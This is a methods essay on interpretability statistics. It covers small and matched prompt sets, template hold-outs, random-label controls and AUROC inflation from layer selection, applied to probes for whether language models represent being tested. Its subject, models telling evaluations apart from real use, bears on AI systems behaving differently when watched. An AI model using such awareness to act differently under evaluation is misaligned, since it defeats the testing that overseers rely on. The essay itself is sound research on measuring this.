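"On the Biology of a Large Language Model" reports that its attribution graphs gave satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts tried, and it describes the published cases as "existence proofs" and a biased sample. This selection matters little for a claim about one prompt if the intervention on it is convincing, but it means the cases can't be used to estimate how often a mechanism occurs. The researchers fixed the feature labels and groupings before measuring the effects of interventions, so they could not adjust a label to fit a result. Some effects on other features follow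 automatically from the intervention method, so the researchers treat changes in the model's output as the most important evidence.

A mechanism can have a perfect record on a small set of prompts and still have a substantial failure rate. If it fails on 17% of a population of prompts, it will still succeed on all 16 prompts in a random sample about 5% of the time. It is also hard to show that a behaviour is absent. A behaviour that occurs on one prompt in ten will be missing from 20 random prompts about 12% of the time. Both calculations assume random sampling, which hand-picked prompts do not provide.

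Small sets are also useful for forming hypotheses. Nainani and colleagues found out why the original circuit outperformed the model by comparing where individual heads attended. An average over thousands of prompts would have shown the odd result without explaining it. The hypothesis then needs testing on other prompts, because it will fit the ones that suggested it.

### Matched pairs

A small set of prompts can have fewer confounds than a large one. Devbunova matched over a thousand benchmark questions to chat messages by length, but the questions and messages still differed in layout. With 16 pairs, a researcher can write both prompts in each pair around the same task and check every word that differs.

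Matching also reduces noise. Suppose that activations vary along some axis with variance σ², and that the two prompts in a pair have a correlation of *r* because they share a task. With *n* pairs, the variance of the difference between the group averages is:

2σ²(1 − *r*) / *n*

For unrelated prompts, *r* is zero. If *r* is 0.9, 16 pairs are as precise as 160 unrelated prompts on each side.

Heidari and colleagues found such a direction with 16 prompt pairs, which were separate from all four datasets they used afterwards. They set a classification threshold using WildChat, a collection of real conversations, and two benchmarks, GSM8K and TruthfulQA. Their main test compared other WildChat prompts with questions from MASK, an honesty benchmark. Each of the six models had an AUROC above 0.7 at its best layer, so 32 short prompts were enough to find a direction that separated quite different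 texts.

The result was less consistent than this suggests. In Nemotron3-49B, the direction worked only in the first few layers with the last token. With averaging over tokens, the AUROC in the middle and late layers was about 0.3, so the direction ranked the two groups the wrong way round. A threshold from GSM8K and TruthfulQA therefore gave worse-than-chance accuracy on MASK.

Matching prompts cannot show which part of the remaining difference matters. In these pairs, the real user and the AI evaluator differ both in whether the model is being tested and in whether it is talking to a person or an AI. A direction for either difference would separate the pair. The researcher could tell the two differences apart by adding "You are talking to a human evaluator:" and "You are talking to an AI user:".

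Matching also does not make one wording representative of others, as the different results from Noël's wrappers showed, and it leaves the scoring prompts unmatched, since WildChat and MASK differ in topic, style and length.

### Holding out whole templates

Researchers often test a finding on randomly held-out prompts, but this is a weak test if the prompts come from templates. Suppose a contrast set has five templates with 40 fillings each, and the researcher randomly picks 40 of the 200 prompts for testing. The chance that at least one template is missing from the test set is only about 1 in 5,000. She is almost certainly testing whether the finding holds for new names and objects in familiar sentences.

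Each template may have its own shortcut. In one, the prompts that announce a test might end with a colon, and in another they might mention a grade. A classifier could learn all five shortcuts and get a perfect score on the random test set without learning anything the templates have in common.

To test that, the researcher can train on four templates, test on the fifth, and repeat until she has held out each one. Suppose the AUROCs are 0.98, 0.97, 0.96, 0.95 and 0.55. She should report all five, because the average of 0.88 doesn't show that the classifier barely beats chance on one template. The average is also imprecise, because it depends on five templates rather than 200 prompts. An ordinary 95% confidence interval would run from about 0.65 to beyond 1, the highest possible AUROC.

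Choosing the layer or the threshold using all five templates can spoil this test, because information about the held-out template then affects the result. The classifier may also recognise names and objects that appear in every template, so she should hold out some of those as well.

A random split exaggerates a score more when the prompts are more alike. Noël tested a bag-of-words model on the 400 scoring prompts for evaluation awareness, only 5 of which were repeats of others. Keeping repeats on the same side of the split lowered the AUROC from 0.994 to 0.993. The drop could be much larger for prompts built from templates, because many of them would be near-repeats.

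The held-out template also has to be different enough. Replacing "gave a drink to" with "handed a drink to" tests very little. Even when a template looks new, the model may process it with a familiar circuit, as it did for many of Wu and colleagues' agreement templates. Holding out a whole sentence structure is safer.

Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, show the difference structure can make. They trained small language models on sequences of balanced brackets, such as "([])[]", to predict which of 20 kinds of bracket closes next. The pattern of opening and closing is like a template that the kinds of bracket fill.

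The researchers then simplified each model in ways that interpretability researchers commonly use. In one experiment, they used 1,000 training sequences to find the main axes of variation in the numbers that determine attention. They kept only the top few axes and compared the simplified model with the original on three kinds of test:

- **Familiar patterns with different brackets:** with only four axes, the simplified model made nearly the same predictions as the original.
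- **New patterns:** the original was still almost perfect, but the simplified model often disagreed with it.
- **Deeper nesting than in training:** the original was right about 75% of the time, and the simplified model again matched it less well.

A researcher who tested only familiar patterns would have concluded that four axes explain the model's attention, and would then have wrongly predicted that the model fails on new patterns. Another simplification, which makes the model attend to a single token, was faithful on new patterns but erred in the opposite direction on deeper nesting, where it slightly outperformed the original model.

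The bracket models have only two layers, so the size of these gaps may not carry over to large language models. But Friedman and colleagues also found gaps in larger models that they trained on Java code and tested on other programming languages. The gaps were larger for predictions that require a precise rule, such as matching brackets, than for those with many local clues.

### Directions without the concept

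Held-out prompts show whether a score transfers, but not how high it would be without the concept. Hewitt and Liang introduced control tasks for probing classifiers in 2019 to provide that baseline. A control task, as Joshi and colleagues explain, replaces the real labels with random ones. If a classifier can also learn the random labels, it may be memorising rather than reading a property that the model represents. The difference between the real and control scores is called selectivity. For example, 97% accuracy on real labels would be weak evidence if accuracy on random labels were 95%.

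A difference of means needs a different control, because researchers do not train it on the prompts they use for scoring. Noël therefore randomises the labels of the contrast set:

1. For each pair of prompts, toss a coin to decide which one counts as evaluation.
2. Rebuild the direction from the relabelled pairs.
3. Score it on the same prompts, with the same rule for choosing the layer.
4. Repeat this 200 times and record the mean and spread of the scores.

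If *aᵢ* and *bᵢ* are the activations for the two prompts in pair *i*, and *sᵢ* is randomly 1 or −1, the new direction is:

direction = (1/*n*) × Σ *sᵢ*(*aᵢ* − *bᵢ*)

Noël applied this to the four Qwen2.5 models with up to 7 billion parameters that Manek studied. Manek's released code can format the prompts in two ways and does not record which one produced the published scores, so Noël tried both. Each score is the distance of the best AUROC from 0.5. The average control score was between 70% and 116% of the published one. For the 7-billion-parameter model, the published score was 0.190, while the controls averaged 0.220 with one format and 0.203 with the other.

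For the smallest model, the published score was 0.211. The control scored 0.148 with one format, about two standard deviations lower, and 0.206 with the other, almost equal to the published score. No model's score exceeded its control by two standard deviations with both formats.

Content-free directions score this well partly because the two groups of scoring prompts are so different that even an arbitrary direction will pick up some difference in layout, topic or length. Noël found an average AUROC of about 0.60 for random directions at a single layer, ignoring which group scored higher. With 400 prompts split evenly, sampling error alone would give about 0.52.

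Choosing the best-scoring layer raises the score further, because each layer is another chance to get a high score. The table assumes that a content-free direction's AUROC at each layer is normally distributed around 0.5 with a standard deviation of 0.12, which gives roughly the 0.60 average that Noël observed.

| Independent layers | Typical best distance from 0.5 | Corresponding AUROC |
|---|---|---|
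| 1 | 0.08 | 0.58 |
| 4 | 0.17 | 0.67 |
| 10 | 0.22 | 0.72 |
| 28 | 0.27 | 0.77 |

Neighbouring layers have similar activations, so a model with 28 layers provides far fewer than 28 independent chances at a high score. The control scores above correspond to between 3 and 10. An AUROC that would be impressive for a layer the researcher chose in advance can therefore be unremarkable for the best of many layers.

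Heidari and colleagues also used random directions as a control and found average AUROCs close to 0.5 at every layer. This is useful evidence, but their main claim is about the best layer. The matching control would take each random direction's score at its best layer and compare those scores with the real ones.

A score below the control on these prompts cannot show that the model has the concept, though the model may still have it. Beating the control does not prove that a direction represents the concept either. If every test prompt has lettered options, the real direction includes layout, while a control built from random labels includes neither layout nor the concept. A direction that represents only layout could therefore beat its control easily. The control guards against high scores from arbitrary directions, but removing confounds still requires matched or crossed prompts.

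### A study plan for one claim

The researcher in the opening example used 40 prompts to conclude that a model represents being tested. A better study could test the narrower claim that, in this model, announced tests differ from ordinary use along a direction that also separates the two for new announcements and new tasks. This claim is about association, so she does not need interventions to test it.

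She first defines the population as single-turn English requests of up to 200 words that state whether the exchange is a test. This excludes unannounced tests, which may matter more for safety, but her prompts would provide no evidence about them.

Three people each write two test announcements and two descriptions of ordinary use, which gives six of each and 36 possible pairs. The researcher also prepares ten task templates with ten fillings each, half of them in a multiple-choice layout. Every task appears with all 12 framings, so neither layout nor topic can distinguish the groups. The model processes each of the resulting 1,200 prompts only once, because the 36 directions, one per pair, are computed from the same activations.

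For each wrapper, she builds a direction from eight of the task templates. She scores it on the other two, using only the ten framings that are not part of the wrapper. Each score therefore compares 100 test prompts with 100 ordinary ones, and she used none of their framings or task templates to build the direction. She repeats this until she has held out every task template.

Randomly swapping the labels within each pair would not work as a control here, because within one wrapper the difference between the two framings is nearly the same for every task. If 44 of 80 pairs keep their labels and 36 switch, most of the difference cancels, but the remainder still points almost exactly along the original direction. The AUROC depends only on a vector's direction, not its length, so the control would score as well as the original. This problem is much smaller for the published contrast set, where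 the questions vary.

Instead, she can subtract one test announcement from another, and one description of ordinary use from another. The resulting 30 directions reflect differences in wording but should contain little about being tested. Some announcements may suggest a test more strongly than others, which would make the control slightly too strict.

Before running the model, she writes down her choice of layer 16 and two predictions. She expects a median AUROC of at least 0.8 over the wrappers, and she expects at least 33 of the 36 directions to score above 0.5 by a wider margin than any control falls above or below it. These thresholds are judgement calls, but she cannot change them to suit the data.

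| Step | Cost | Fault it catches |
|---|---|---|
| Name the population | An hour or so, and a narrower claim | Claims about kinds of input that nobody tested |
| Cross the framings | About a day of writing and 1,200 model runs | Results that depend on one wording |
| Hold out task templates and framings | No extra runs, but less data for each direction | Shortcuts that work only on familiar prompts |
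| Score content-free directions | No extra runs | High scores that arbitrary differences in wording could produce |
| Fix the predictions in advance | A page of text, and less freedom to adapt the analysis | Criteria chosen to fit the results |
| Report all 36 scores | One table | Averages that hide failures or reversals |
| Release the prompts, code and scores | A day or two of preparation | Mistakes and undocumented choices that others could find |

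Noël's main results, for ten models and 36 wrappers, took about six hours to compute on one consumer graphics card. Writing good framings takes longer, and having other people check them takes even more effort.

Recording predictions before seeing the data takes little effort but can be uncomfortable. Noël recorded two predictions before looking at data from the later model families, and one of them failed. Noël also changed a threshold after seeing the data, which fixing it in advance would have prevented. The sign of the trend had to agree across halves of the data at least 75% of the time. It agreed 70% of the time, and Noël switched to a criterion that covered only the wrappers with the steepest trends, which the data met. The final verdict uses neither criterion and depends only on how closely the slopes themselves agreed across halves.

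Releasing prompts has some drawbacks besides the work of preparing them. Licences may prevent researchers from sharing benchmark questions, and developers may train later models on the released text, which would make it less useful for testing them. But Noël could reanalyse the two earlier studies only because both groups had released their materials. The release should include the exact text the model received, with its formatting and line endings, because the choice between Manek's two formats alone changed which models beat their controls.
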